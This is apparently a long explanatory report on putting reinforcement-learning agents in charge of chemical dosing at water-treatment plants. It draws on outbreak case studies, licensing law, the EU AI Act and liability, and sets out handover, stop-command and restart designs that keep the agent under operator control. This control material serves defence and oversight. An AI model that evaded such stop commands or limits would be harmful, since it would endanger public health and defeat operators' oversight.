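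The National Academies' *Global Issues in Water, Sanitation, and Health* includes a timeline by the outbreak's investigators. The turbidity of the treated water at the southern plant had not exceeded 0.4 NTU in ten years. It reached 0.35 NTU on 18 March. From 23 March to 1 April the highest reading each day was at least 0.45 NTU, with peaks of 1.7 NTU on 28 and 30 March. The staff adjusted the dose of the new coagulant, but they had little experience using it when turbidity spiked. They went back to alum on 2 April, and three days later the turbidity was 1.5 NTU. The city then closed the plant, and the mayor told residents to boil their water.

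On the plant's own readings, an interlock set at 0.4 NTU would have stopped the plant on 23 March and caused no false alarms in ten years. The investigators estimate from the arrival dates of 94 short-term visitors who later fell ill that the parasite was in the treated water from 24 March. The northern plant could supply the whole area alone, so closing the southern one need not have left anyone without water.

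This test relies on hindsight, and the staff measured turbidity only every eight hours, so continuous meters might have picked up brief spikes in earlier years. The northern plant's water also reached 0.45 NTU that spring, so the same interlock might have stopped both plants. Somebody would then have had to choose between supplying cloudy water and supplying none. People should make that choice, because it depends on the needs of firefighters and hospitals and on whether residents will actually boil their water.

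A simpler system that alerted operators only when the water violated state or federal standards would not have alerted them, because the water met the standards of the time. A feedforward rule based on the incoming water wouldn't have helped much either, because the investigators found no correlation between the turbidity of the treated and untreated water.

It is hard to say whether a learning agent would have done better than the staff. It would have had only six months of records with the new coagulant, none from a spring melt. But with a continuous meter, it could have adjusted the dose 96 times between the staff's eight-hourly checks, and might have found a better one sooner. It would also have needed working instruments. *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection transmitted through the public water supply* (1994), as quoted in the engineering magazine Create, reports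 that an inspection of the plant found a monitor meant to help operators set the coagulant dose incorrectly installed and therefore not in use.

Milwaukee later installed continuous turbidity meters on every filter, with alarms and automatic shutdown. The investigators noted that customers' complaints about the water rose sharply before anyone recognised the outbreak, which might have drawn attention to the turbidity. An operator can take calls from customers, but a dosing agent would not normally receive their complaints.

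### Walkerton, 2000

The failure at Walkerton, an Ontario town of 4,800 people, was mainly human. Heavy rain in May 2000 washed bacteria from farm manure into a shallow well. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. Dennis O'Connor, who led the public inquiry, concluded in *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (2002) that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors would have prevented the outbreak.

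Operators measure the residual, which is the chlorine left after some has reacted with contamination. Walkerton was supposed to keep a residual of 0.5 mg/L after 15 minutes. The operators routinely added too little chlorine, and for more than 20 years they had skipped most of the daily measurements and invented the results. On 13 May the foreman visited Well 5 and recorded 0.75 mg/L without measuring. O'Connor found that a real measurement would almost certainly have shown no chlorine left. Daily checks would not have prevented the outbreak but would very probably have made it much smaller.

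These records would also have misled a learning agent. The National Academies volume reports that operators typically wrote either 0.5 or 0.75 for every day of the month. An agent trained on those numbers would have learned that the residual hardly changed, whatever the weather, and that the low doses were enough. A plant should therefore train its agent on readings taken directly from instruments, and check any handwritten figures against those readings before using them.

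O'Connor assumed that proper monitors at Well 5 would have had an alarm and probably an automatic shut-off, because nobody staffed the well around the clock and the town had two other wells. But Well 6 could supply only about half the town's demand, and Well 7 had no working chlorinator that weekend. A shut-off would have kept out the contaminated water but left the town short of water. The operators would then have been tempted to turn on Well 7 without chlorine, which the general manager, Stan Koebel, did anyway on 15 May and allowed to continue for four days. An interlock needs a safe alternative supply that somebody checks regularly.

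A serious alarm should go to someone outside the plant as well as to the person in charge, whose mistake may have caused it. On 17 May a laboratory told Koebel that samples contained *E. coli*, but it didn't tell the health authorities. Koebel then assured them that the water was fine. O'Connor estimates that 300 to 400 people would have avoided illness if Koebel had told the truth on 19 May. Another employee, Robert McKay, telephoned the environment ministry anonymously to report failed samples.

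### Oldsmar, 2021

At the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, a person caught the problem and may also have caused it. On 5 February 2021, the setpoint for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that reduces acidity, rose from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. An operator saw the change and immediately reversed it. *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021), from the American Society of Civil Engineers, reports the county sheriff's announcement that a hacker had entered the system remotely.

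Two years later, Al Braithwaite, the former city manager, called it a "non-event" and said the FBI's leading theory was that the operator who reported the change had made it by accident. The FBI said only that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion, and the sheriff's investigation was still open in April 2023, according to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023). An accident now looks more likely than it did in 2021, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

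The best safeguard is the same in either case. CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency and others, recommends physical limits such as a small chemical pump or tank. If a pump can deliver at most twice the normal dose, a setpoint of 11,100 parts per million produces only 200, whoever entered it. The same pump would also limit an agent if somebody had changed its software limits. Braithwaite said in 2021 that acidity alarms would have alerted staff in time, but the operator acted first, so the incident didn't test the alarms.

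The operator had also noticed someone using the system remotely that morning but, according to the sheriff, thought little of it because supervisors often did so. Unusual changes could be even easier to overlook with a learning agent running. An operator used to seeing the agent move a setpoint every five minutes may not notice when a person moves it. The screen should label each change with its source, and any change outside the agent's usual range should set off an alarm.

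### A handover, step by step

The incidents suggest that a plant should not wait for a person before it does anything, and should not rely on one person once it has called for help. Suppose that at 2 a.m. one of the invented plant's river meters reads 20 NTU and another reads 60. The agent has set the dose at 11 mg/L. A handover might go like this:

1. At 2:10 the meters have disagreed for three readings in a row, so the monitor takes control away from the agent and cancels its pending commands.
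2. The fallback controller takes over using the higher reading. Its rule gives 12 mg/L, and the dose reaches that level by 2:15.
3. The system calls the operator on duty at 2:10, a second operator at 2:20 and a supervisor at 2:30.
4. The fallback controller keeps control until one of them accepts it. Opening the alarm doesn't count as accepting, since the operator may only be reading it.
5. If nobody has accepted by 3:10, the plant stops sending water to the reservoir and the town uses stored water. The interlock does this sooner if the filtered water turns cloudy.

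Waiting for three readings delays the alarm by 10 minutes but avoids calling people about a single bad reading. A check that runs every five minutes and wrongly trips once in 10,000 times would produce about 10 false alarms a year. Seven such checks would produce more than one a week, and operators would soon stop hurrying to answer them.

While it waits, the agent can keep calculating doses for the operator to compare, but it shouldn't send any. An agent that learns in service should also pause its learning. Otherwise, it may learn from the dirty meter that water at 20 NTU needs 12 mg/L, and overdose the water the next time the river is clean.

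The operator needs to see which readings disagree, what controls the dose now, how much coagulant is still moving through the plant and when the reservoir will run low. Someone woken at 2 a.m., perhaps out of practice at dosing by hand, should not have to work these out from raw sensor readings. The most useful first instruction may be simple, such as to test a sample of river water by hand.

Some operators will respond from home, and remote access raises the same security problem as at Oldsmar. CISA recommends that remote users only be able to view the screen until someone at the site approves further access, but at night there may be nobody at the site. One compromise is to let the remote operator stop the agent or close the reservoir valve, but not widen the limits or restart the agent.

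### Restarting

The licensed operator on duty should decide when to restart the agent, after finding the cause of the handover. A vendor may help with the diagnosis but shouldn't restart the agent remotely. Software shouldn't restart it just because the readings look normal, as happened with the heating network's agent. Some regulators forbid automatic restarts after a major alarm.

An outbreak at North Battleford, Saskatchewan, shows why normal readings may not be enough to tell whether a plant is working properly. In March 2001 workers emptied and repaired a tank where solids settle out of the water. According to the Safe Drinking Water Foundation's *North Battleford Case Study*, a night employee had instructions to discard the water until turbidity fell below 5 NTU and free chlorine reached 2.0. The employee waited until turbidity was 2.29 and chlorine was 2.15, then let the water through.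 But solids had stopped settling in the tank, and they didn't settle properly for another five weeks. More than 7,000 people fell ill with *Cryptosporidium*.

The employee followed the instructions. An automatic controller with the same two thresholds would have opened the valve too. The instructions should also have required a check that the solids were settling, and the plant should have stopped supplying water when they weren't.

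At the invented plant, the agent could reasonably restart by recommending doses for three hours, the time a dose change takes to have its full effect, while the operator compares the recommendations with a jar test. The agent could then resume control. The log should record who restarted the agent and why. At Walkerton, Well 5 was off for about 15 hours during the critical weekend, and the inquiry never established who or what turned it off.

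### Why a stop command must cancel pending actions

*A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a November 2026 Water Online column by Gleb Tsipursky, states an easily overlooked rule in its title. Stopping the program that chooses actions doesn't necessarily stop the actions it has already sent.

Suppose the invented plant's agent detects mud coming at 14:00 and sends the pump's controller a schedule of six increases of 0.5 mg/L, one every five minutes. The operator notices that the river meter is dirty and presses stop at 14:07, when the dose has gone from 10 to 11 mg/L. If the stop only shuts down the agent, the controller still makes the other four increases and the dose reaches 13 mg/L at 14:25. The operator, who believes the agent is off, may blame the pump. Commands can also be delayed when the network loses its connection and arrive half an hour late, after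 the operator has set a different dose.

One solution is to attach a number to every command. While the agent is in control, the number might be 41, and the pump's controller accepts only commands marked 41. Pressing stop changes the controller's number to 42, so it rejects all earlier commands, even those that arrive late. The agent can't get the new number until an operator restarts it. Each command should also expire after five minutes, in case the stop signal gets lost.

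Cancelling a backwash halfway through could leave valves open and a filter out of service, so the plant's ordinary sequence software should finish the backwash or move the equipment to a safe position. Nothing can reverse the effect of coagulant already in the tank, so the water may keep changing for hours after a stop.

Plants should also test what happens when a stop command fails. *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes starting with this test for broadband networks, and capping what an agent can do before a person signs off. At a water plant, staff could disconnect the agent's server during a planned dose change and check what the pump does. A switch beside the pump that physically cuts off the agent's signal would give them another way to stop the agent.

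### Places with no skilled operator

This assumes that somebody skilled can eventually arrive. Adam White, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who worked on the Drayton Valley research, makes the best argument for giving agents more autonomy where that isn't true. He told Davidson that remote communities can't always count on having skilled operators. If filters foul or contaminated water enters the plant, there may be nobody to notice, and replacing the filters can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

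Without an agent, such a community may go a week with nobody adjusting the dose. Walkerton strengthens the case for an agent. Its operators were licensed and visited the wells daily, but O'Connor found that they lacked the training to recognise that Well 5 was vulnerable. An agent could improve on that without matching a good operator.

But remote plants also have the least help when the agent fails, because nobody is there to clean the meter, replace the pump or accept a handover. Suppose a remote plant without an agent has the wrong dose 5% of the time, or 438 hours a year. With an agent, the dose is wrong only when the agent fails, which happens twice a year. If each failure raises an alarm and a technician arrives within two days, the dose is wrong for at most 96 hours a year, and the agent is clearly worth having. If each failure goes unnoticed for 10 days, the dose is wrong for 480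 hours, and the community was better off without the agent. In this invented case, noticing failures quickly matters more than how well the agent chooses doses.

A plant can get much of what White wants from an agent without using one. A continuous turbidity meter with an automatic shut-off can detect cloudy water at night, and CISA recommends physical limits, particularly for small systems that can't afford much cybersecurity. A remote community should have these first, along with a spare meter and enough stored water to last until a technician can get there. An agent could then adjust the dose while a licensed operator in another town watches the plant, with a local resident trained to clean the meters and close the reservoir valve by hand. If bad weather can delay the technician for four days, a community with two days of stored water should get a larger tank before it gets a better agent.

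## What does the law reserve for licensed operators, and who answers for the agent?

A remote plant may need a licensed operator in another town for legal as well as practical reasons. In the United States, federal policy reserves certain decisions about drinking water for people with a licence, which most water laws call a certificate. Congress asked for national minimum standards in 1996, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its *Final guidelines for the Certification and Recertification of the Operators* (1999). States apply these guidelines to plants through their own laws. If a state has no certification programme, EPA withholds 20% of the federal grant for that state's drinking-water fund, according to *About Operator Certification*.

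Under the programme review checklist in EPA's *Operator Certification Guidelines* (2000), a state must certify "all operating personnel" whose process control decisions about water quality or quantity affect public health, and a certified operator must be available on every shift. EPA declined to list these decisions. State representatives had agreed that no national list could cover every situation, so each state determines which decisions count.

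### Pennsylvania's definition

Pennsylvania's rules are a good test case because they cover automatic control directly. The Pennsylvania Code's *Administration of the Water and Wastewater Systems Operators’ Certification Program* (2010) defines a process control decision as one that maintains or changes water quality or quantity "in a manner that may affect the public health or environment". The state's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) defines the term more broadly on its web page *Operator Certification*, as any action to maintain or change the quality or quantity of the water being treated.

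The two wordings can give different answers for small adjustments. On a clear day, moving the invented plant's dose from 10 to 10.1 mg/L is very unlikely to affect anyone's health. The web page would still reserve that change for a licensed operator, while the regulation arguably would not. The regulation is the law, so its wording should settle a dispute. But it doesn't generally exempt an agent that makes small changes, because 20 cuts of 0.1 mg/L add up to 2 mg/L. The word "maintains" also matters, because leaving the dose at 10 mg/L while mud arrives is a decision.

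A licensed operator must make every process control decision, on site or remotely, and must be reachable whenever a decision is needed. Employees without a licence may act only under written procedures that a licensed operator has approved. Pennsylvania DEP holds the licensed operator legally responsible for the plant's proper operation, even when somebody else follows the procedure.

### Is a dose change the agent's decision or the operator's?

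Suppose the agent at the invented plant cuts the dose from 10 to 9.5 mg/L at 3 a.m., while the operator on call is asleep. A lawyer could call the change an unlicensed decision, the operator's own decision carried out by equipment, or something like an employee's work under an approved procedure.

Pennsylvania expressly allows a plant owner to use a programmable logic controller (a small industrial computer) or supervisory software to "monitor, maintain or make decisions regarding any process control activity". That wording was still in force in January 2025, according to the Pennsylvania Code's *PLCs and SCADA*. The agent's changes could still be called unlicensed decisions, because only an individual can hold a Pennsylvania certificate and a certified operator must make all process control decisions. On this view, the plant could run the agent only in advisory mode. But the same argument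 would seem to prohibit ordinary automation, which also changes flows and doses at 3 a.m.

The permission requires a licensed operator to monitor the system and be able to adjust it, and the plant must have an emergency plan for making decisions when the system is down. The Pennsylvania Environmental Quality Board, the state's rule-making body, explained the purpose in its order adopting the rules, *Administration of the Water and Wastewater Systems Operators’ Certification Program*, saying that owners could use such systems to ensure that a certified operator makes process control decisions properly. This supports treating the system's output as the operator's decision, as with a PID controller that holds a setpoint somebody entered.

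An agent that writes setpoints into the same control system might qualify, but the regulation's definition of supervisory software is an obstacle. It describes software that controls equipment using "predetermined criteria" and acts on conditions or thresholds that the operator has defined. At the hypothetical plant, the operator defined the range of 8 to 14 mg/L and the largest permitted step, but nobody defined a rule that gives 9.5 mg/L for tonight's readings. The agent learned to choose that value through training.

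The agent's vendor could reply that a frozen policy is predetermined because its rule no longer changes after training. The operator also approved the reward, and so at least the purpose of the cut. This argument is fairly strong when the limits are narrow. An operator who allows 9.5 to 10.5 mg/L has in effect chosen 10, give or take 5%. But if the limits are 0 to 20 mg/L, the operator has chosen very little, and it would be odd to call the resulting dose the operator's decision.

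Treating the agent like an employee under an approved procedure raises a different problem. The procedure must name the operator in responsible charge (the licensed operator whom the owner designates to make these decisions), the people who may use it and the treatment processes it covers. It must also list the readings that require action and the correct response to each. That operator must sign and date the procedure. Any electronic copy must match the signed paper and show evidence of any tampering.

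An instruction such as "If the river passes 40 NTU, raise the dose to 11 mg/L" would easily meet those requirements, but a neural network with thousands of numerical weights would not. A plant could print the weights and have someone sign them, but the signature would not mean that anyone had understood them. The regulation also treats these procedures as a tool for operators under direct supervision and defines an operator as an individual, so work under a procedure is only an analogy for what the agent does.

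Online learning weakens both arguments for letting the agent act. Suppose the operator tests the agent on Monday and it chooses 10 mg/L for a given set of readings. By Friday it chooses 9.2 mg/L for the same readings. The criteria were not predetermined in any useful sense, since nobody knew on Monday what they would be on Friday. If the plant had treated Monday's policy as an approved procedure, the software would no longer match the signed paper copy. Under the Pennsylvania rules the paper copy prevails, so the official dose would still be 10 mg/L.

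At the invented plant, a dose of 8 mg/L is within the limits and safe in clean water, but dangerous during a surge of mud. A vendor could argue that the operator's approval still holds because the learning method and the limits haven't changed, but that would be reasonable only if every dose within the limits were safe in every river condition. The operator's approval would be more meaningful if the operator approved each new version before it went into service.

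No US regulator appears to have published a ruling on which description is right. The choice matters because it changes who is exposed if the 3 a.m. cut causes a violation:

| How the law might treat the cut | Who answers in Pennsylvania | What online learning changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed decision | Mainly the owner, who must ensure that licensed operators make these decisions | Nothing, since closed-loop mode is already unlawful |
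| Operator's decision, carried out by equipment | The licensed operator who made the decision | The criteria are no longer predetermined |
| Work under an approved procedure | The operator in responsible charge, if a provision of the procedure directly caused the violation | The software no longer matches what the operator signed |

A utility should ask its state regulator for a written answer before it installs an agent. The request should describe the limits and any online learning, because a general question about "AI" would probably get a general answer.

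### Plants that run with nobody there

Regulators have gone further with unattended plants. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board set out its policy for those treating surface water in its 2012 standards. Before designing the automation, the plant's engineers must write a report that identifies every critical feature, its alarms and the conditions that should shut the plant down. A major alarm must stop the plant automatically, and the plant may not restart itself. The control system must be able to make adjustments in response to minor alarms, and a dosing agent would most naturally fit in this role.

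A licensed operator must be on standby at all times, able to control the plant remotely and close enough to reach it in reasonable time. A licensed operator must also visit the plant at least once a day. Staff must test the communication and control systems every week, and the plant needs enough stored water to keep supplying the town through a shutdown.

The plant must also plan a demonstration of at least six months, with a licensed operator on duty throughout. It must test each critical component by deliberately challenging it, then deal with every problem and alarm that comes up. At the invented plant, the test might involve covering the turbidity meter's light to see whether the dose falls. If the agent keeps learning after the six months, the plant will be running software that the demonstration did not test.

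These requirements apply because the plant is unstaffed, whatever kind of controller it uses. Under this policy, a utility that wants to run unstaffed at night on PID controllers would need the six-month demonstration, while one that keeps its night shift and adds a learning agent might not. That seems backwards if the night shift can't tell why the agent changes the dose.

The Board's current edition dates from 2022, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards*, so a new project should start from that text, but the legally binding edition may be older. In March 2024, the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Appendix 5-A* still contained the 2012 edition. Wyoming has adopted parts of the 2018 edition, according to the Wyoming Environmental Quality Council's *Statement of Principal Reasons for Adoption*. The Board's policy on unattended plants is a policy statement,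 not a recommended standard, and the Minnesota Department of Health notes that some statements may never become standards.

State rules differ a good deal. The South Carolina Department of Environmental Services requires an operator of the right grade to be at a surface-water plant whenever it produces water for the public, so an agent there could not replace the night shift. The department allows remote monitoring of groundwater plants if the equipment has written approval. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic Equipment* allows automatic shutdown as long as a person restarts the process, with an exception for groundwater plants whose treatment is sealed off from contamination. The Virginia Administrative Code requires that staff be able to run pumps and chemical feeders by hand, independently of the automatic system.

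Wisconsin requires unattended plants to have a daily visit and an alarm for chemical feeds outside their desired range. If an agent picks the dose and the range simply follows its latest choice, the alarm will sound when the pump fails to deliver that dose but never when the dose itself is wrong, so a person should set the range. Under the Wisconsin Administrative Code, each violation costs between $10 and $5,000, and each day counts separately, so a month-long violation could cost $300 to $150,000. The code also lets an owner who finds a requirement impracticable propose an alternative, which the state may accept if it has extra benefits and adequate safeguards and substantially complies with the rules.

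Alberta, where Drayton Valley is, emphasizes supervision. Under an older guideline from Alberta Environment & Sustainable Resource Development, certification is meant to ensure that qualified operators supervise the daily operation of municipal plants. Operators who are not in charge don't always need a certificate, and each plant's approval sets the requirements. An agent working within limits that operators manage fits this wording more easily than Pennsylvania's, which requires the operator to make every decision. But a plant's approval can be stricter than the guideline.

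### The nuclear comparison

Section 50.54 of the US federal nuclear regulations forbids a plant's owner to let anyone but a licensed operator manipulate the reactor's controls, with exceptions for supervised trainees and a few other cases. The controls are the mechanisms that directly affect the reactor's power or its reactivity, which governs whether the chain reaction speeds up or slows down. Staff may use other equipment that could affect the reactor's power, but only if a licensed operator at the controls knows and consents.

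A water law modeled on the nuclear rule would settle the argument about small adjustments. The coagulant pump would count as a control, so the law would cover every change to its setting, whether 0.1 or 5 mg/L. The law would not settle whether a machine may make the change, because the nuclear rule restricts people. Automatic systems have long moved the control rods in some reactors and shut reactors down in emergencies, with licensed operators present.

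A learning agent would face a second barrier in a nuclear plant, where owners have to evaluate changes to the plant's design and procedures before making them, and some changes also need the regulator's approval. An agent that rewrote its own policy every night would fit very badly into that process. Water plants that use online learning could adopt a smaller version of it by deciding in advance which software changes need a new review.

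In October 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a general licence for operators of reactors that stay safe without human action. The owner would run an approved training programme, and the commission would no longer license each operator individually. The proposal would also let an automatic system, instead of a person, refuse a grid request for a power change that the reactor could not safely make. An executive order of May 2025 then told the commission to revise its regulations and issue final rules by November 2026. A reactor owner should therefore rely on the text now in force and treat the 2024 wording only as evidence of the commission's thinking.

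The principle behind the proposal is sensible for water too. How strict the licence is would depend on what happens if nobody acts. A plant with an independent interlock and two days of stored water can tolerate an absent operator much better than one that sends its water straight to the town.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the software itself. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing or operating the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that controls coagulant dosing at a French drinking-water plant might be covered, but software like Veolia's at its French wastewater plants presumably falls outside this category because wastewater is not on the list.

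Whether it does depends on the meaning of "safety component". Article 3 defines this as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health or property. A bad coagulant dose can let *Cryptosporidium* through the filter, so a dosing agent seems to meet the second part of the definition. The Act's introductory notes, which guide its interpretation, are narrower. They describe safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or equipment but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. One of their examples is a system for monitoring water pressure.

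The invented plant can run without its agent, because the feedforward rule can take over. It is less clear whether the agent directly protects anyone. The utility bought it to save coagulant, and the interlock, not the agent, stops cloudy water from reaching the reservoir. There is therefore a reasonable case that an optimiser falls outside the category if it adjusts the dose within tight limits and has an independent interlock behind it. The case fails if the agent also decides when to close the reservoir valve, and it is weak if the limits are wide enough for a wrong dose to do harm before anything else responds. A utility would be wise to plan as though the Act applied, because a court might give more weight to the definition than to the notes.

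Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, guard against trusting it too readily, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A utility could not comply just by naming an operator as the overseer. The operators at ENEOS who telephoned may have doubted that they had this authority.

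The Act addresses online learning more clearly than Pennsylvania's rules do. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, changes that a system makes as it learns don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned for them in the original assessment and documented them. The invented plant's vendor could document that the agent will keep learning within 8 to 14 mg/L, with a fixed reward and a set of tests that it must keep passing. Widening the range to 20 mg/L would fall outside the documented changes. The difficulty is writing tests that would catch a policy that has become worse during the spring melt.

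Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category. The earlier date applies unless the postponement has become law, so a utility should check the EU's consolidated text before relying on the later one.

### When the operator takes the blame

The Act gives duties to both the vendor and the utility, but Pennsylvania's rules on responsibility don't cover the vendor. Under the Pennsylvania Code, operators who make process control decisions are responsible for the consequences unless they reported a problem and the owner failed to respond, or an employee under their supervision acted with malice or negligence. A software company that sends out a faulty update is neither the owner nor an employee, so neither exception addresses its conduct.

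When Pennsylvania was writing the rules, operators objected to their liability, and some commenters proposed wording that would have moved much of it to the owner. The state's Environmental Quality Board refused, saying federal requirements didn't allow the transfer. It did limit the risk in other ways. Fines under the relevant parts of the law apply only if someone disobeys an order from the department, and the Board accepted that responsibility for a decision's consequences has to be judged case by case.

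The danger here is what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that a valve had received the command to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. It had stuck open, and the reactor was losing cooling water. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, although the display had misled them.

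A dosing screen could mislead an operator in the same way. If it shows the dose the agent requested and the pump is worn, the operator could see 10 mg/L while the water gets 8 mg/L. The law might still treat the operator as the person who chose the lower dose.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn in service create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is to blame for what a machine does because neither its maker nor its user can predict it. This is a serious point about individual doses, but it is much less convincing about the system as a whole, because people chose to let the agent learn in service, set its limits, and decided how many meters would check the water. They can answer for those choices even if they did not foresee a particular dose.

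Blame is usually fair only if a person could have known about the danger and prevented it. Suppose the agent at the invented plant cuts the dose because of a dirty meter, and people fall ill. If an alarm sounded for two hours and the operator on duty ignored it, the operator bears a lot of the blame. If the utility cancelled the second meter to save money and put that operator in charge of five plants, the utility is more to blame than the operator. If the vendor installed an update the night before that cut the weight on turbidity from 60 to 20 units per NTU and told nobody, the vendor is most to blame.

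Real cases will often combine all three, so each party needs enough control and information to answer for its own part:

| | What it would need to control | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The limits, the reward weights and the power to stop the agent without asking | The dose requested, the dose delivered and the version of the policy in service |
| Utility | Staffing, maintenance, spare instruments and whether an update is installed | How often operators step in, and every concern they have reported |
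| Vendor | How it trains, tests and releases each version | Changes to the plant's equipment, and failures at its other sites |

The conditions in the operator's row are the hardest to meet. An operator can't check a neural network, and it would be unfair to make them answer for a flaw that only the vendor could have found. They can fairly answer for limits they chose, alarms they received and whether they used a stop button they were free to press. If the utility's managers set the limits and the vendor chose the reward, the operator should be blamed for very little, even if holding the license implies otherwise.

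Pennsylvania's reporting rule gives operators some protection. It requires them to tell the owner about conditions that may cause a violation, including the suspected cause and any lack of resources. An operator who notices that the agent cuts the dose whenever the meter is dirty should report it. The Pennsylvania Environmental Quality Board dropped a requirement that such reports be in writing, but an operator who may later have to prove that the owner ignored a warning should put the warning in writing. The rule helps only with problems the operator can see, which is another reason to show the delivered dose next to the requested one.

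The contract between the utility and the vendor has to cover what licensing law leaves out. It should bar the vendor from remotely changing the policy, the reward or the limits without approval from a named licensed operator, and require the vendor to report failures at other plants. It should also require the utility to tell the vendor about new pumps or meters, since the vendor can't fairly answer for an agent trained on equipment the plant no longer has.

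People may need compensation even when nobody is to blame, for example if they fall ill because of a fault that no test had revealed. The utility can usually insure against this and pay the people harmed more easily than an individual operator can. It can then try to recover some of the money from the vendor, but it will need records of what each version of the agent did. Article 26 of the EU Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Six months of logs would be enough to investigate one night of bad dosing, but membranes wear out over several years, so the utility should keep the dosing and backwash logs for as long as the membrane is in service.

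## How much evidence should an agent need before it is given more?

The logs that help to settle blame after a failure are also a utility's main evidence for deciding whether to widen an agent's limits. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical order for the tests before full deployment. The agent runs first on past situations it did not train on, then in a simulator, then on replayed plant data. Next it runs in the background beside the existing controller, and after that it gets a limited live trial. It goes into full use only after staff have tested the monitoring and the procedure for switching back to the old controller. A water plant would add advisory mode before the live trial.

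### What past records leave out

Replaying records takes few resources and harms nobody. Software feeds the agent last year's readings and logs the doses it would have chosen. Those doses are difficult to judge because the records show only what happened after the operators' own choices.

A standard method, off-policy evaluation, gives each recorded result a weight:

$$w=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}$$

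Here $\pi$ is the agent's probability of choosing the recorded action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu$ is the operators' probability of choosing it. Suppose the invented dosing plant has records of 100 days with similar river water, and the operators dosed at 10 mg/L on 90 days and at 9 mg/L on the other 10. For an agent that always chose 9, the 90 days get a weight of 0 and the 10 days a weight of 10, so the estimate depends entirely on those 10 days. For an agent that always chose 8.7, every day gets a weight of 0, so the records contain no direct evidence. Bloor and colleagues suggest in their survey that such methods could reduce the risk of deployment, since plants have years of data, but the data help only where operators varied what they did.

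*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this mismatch with a "concentrability coefficient". When the coefficient is small, the records cover what the best policy would do, but when it is infinite, nobody can learn a better policy from the records without further assumptions. This is a problem for coagulant dosing, because the largest savings would come from doses lower than any operator has tried.

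One such assumption is that similar doses have similar effects, so 10 days at 9 mg/L give some idea of what 8.7 mg/L would do. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes methods that smooth across actions in this way, and notes that observational records can never cover every value of a continuous action. Smoothing seems reasonable for 8.7 mg/L but not for 6 mg/L, where there may be too little coagulant to make the particles clump.

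The 10 days may also be unusual. Perhaps the operators chose 9 mg/L when the water looked easy to treat, for reasons they didn't write down. Comparing only days with the same temperature and organic carbon would reduce this bias, but might leave only two or three days to compare. These problems can lead a plant to choose the wrong agent. In a pricing simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, offline evaluation ranked the candidate policies incorrectly when the log lacked the states they visited.

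A water plant can get some of the missing evidence from jar tests at 8 or 8.5 mg/L, since nobody drinks the test water. The tests would show whether a low dose clears the water, but not how it affects the membrane over months.

### Choosing an agent's settings from records

In their August 2026 study, Coblin and colleagues used the Drayton Valley records for the more modest purpose of choosing an agent's learning rate before putting the agent into service. The learning rate determines how far each new reading moves the agent's estimates. If it is too low, the agent adapts slowly when the river changes, and if it is too high, the agent reacts to noise. Their agent only predicted sensor readings, so no dose depended on it.

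The team trained agents with different learning rates inside models of the plant and ranked the rates by prediction error. They then compared this ranking with one from replaying real readings that the models had not seen. The two rankings largely matched for the nearest-neighbour models, which simulate the plant by continuing from similar past moments. They did not match for the neural network models, whose simulated readings soon broke down. As a precaution, the team built five versions of each nearest-neighbour model, each leaving out a different block of data, and judged each learning rate by its worst rank.

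The results for later seasons are less encouraging. The team used readings from April, May and July 2023 to compare a model built from a year of data, ending in March 2023, with one built from a single week. The model built from a year of data produced more realistic sequences of water temperature but less realistic sequences of turbidity, and the results for membrane pressure were mixed. The turbidity result is a weakness because a dosing agent depends heavily on turbidity.

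In another test, the team trained an agent on six months of data and built the model from the other six. On the real pressure readings, low learning rates worked well in April. The lowest rates did worse as the test period moved further from the training data, because the agent had more to relearn. The model correctly predicted that the agent would need to adapt, but it didn't match what each month required. Starting the model from past moments that resembled the test month made little difference, even though the team chose those moments using readings a plant would not have in advance.

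A plant could therefore use such a model to pick a sensible general setting, but not to check how well an agent will perform next July. Testing doses this way would be even harder, because the model would have to predict the effects of doses that are missing from the records.

### From simulation to narrow control

A simulator based on physics and chemistry can try any dose and, as Salaorni and colleagues point out, offers unlimited samples and harmless exploration. That makes it the best place to test how an agent handles a dirty meter during a mud surge. But the simulator's errors may not be obvious. The heating-network agent that beat the old rules in simulation but lost to them on real equipment had trained in a carefully calibrated simulator. Lademann and colleagues report that several of the calibrated values were at the edge of their permitted ranges, a sign of errors in the model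 or the measurements. An engineer who saw this before a trial should discount the simulated savings.

The next step is shadow mode, in which the agent reads the live instruments and logs the doses it would choose while the operator or existing controller stays in charge. This shows whether the software handles noisy or missing readings and how often its doses differ from the operator's. It can't show how well the agent's doses would work, because they are never applied. If the agent chooses 8.7 mg/L and the operator doses at 10, clear water is evidence only about the 10 mg/L dose.

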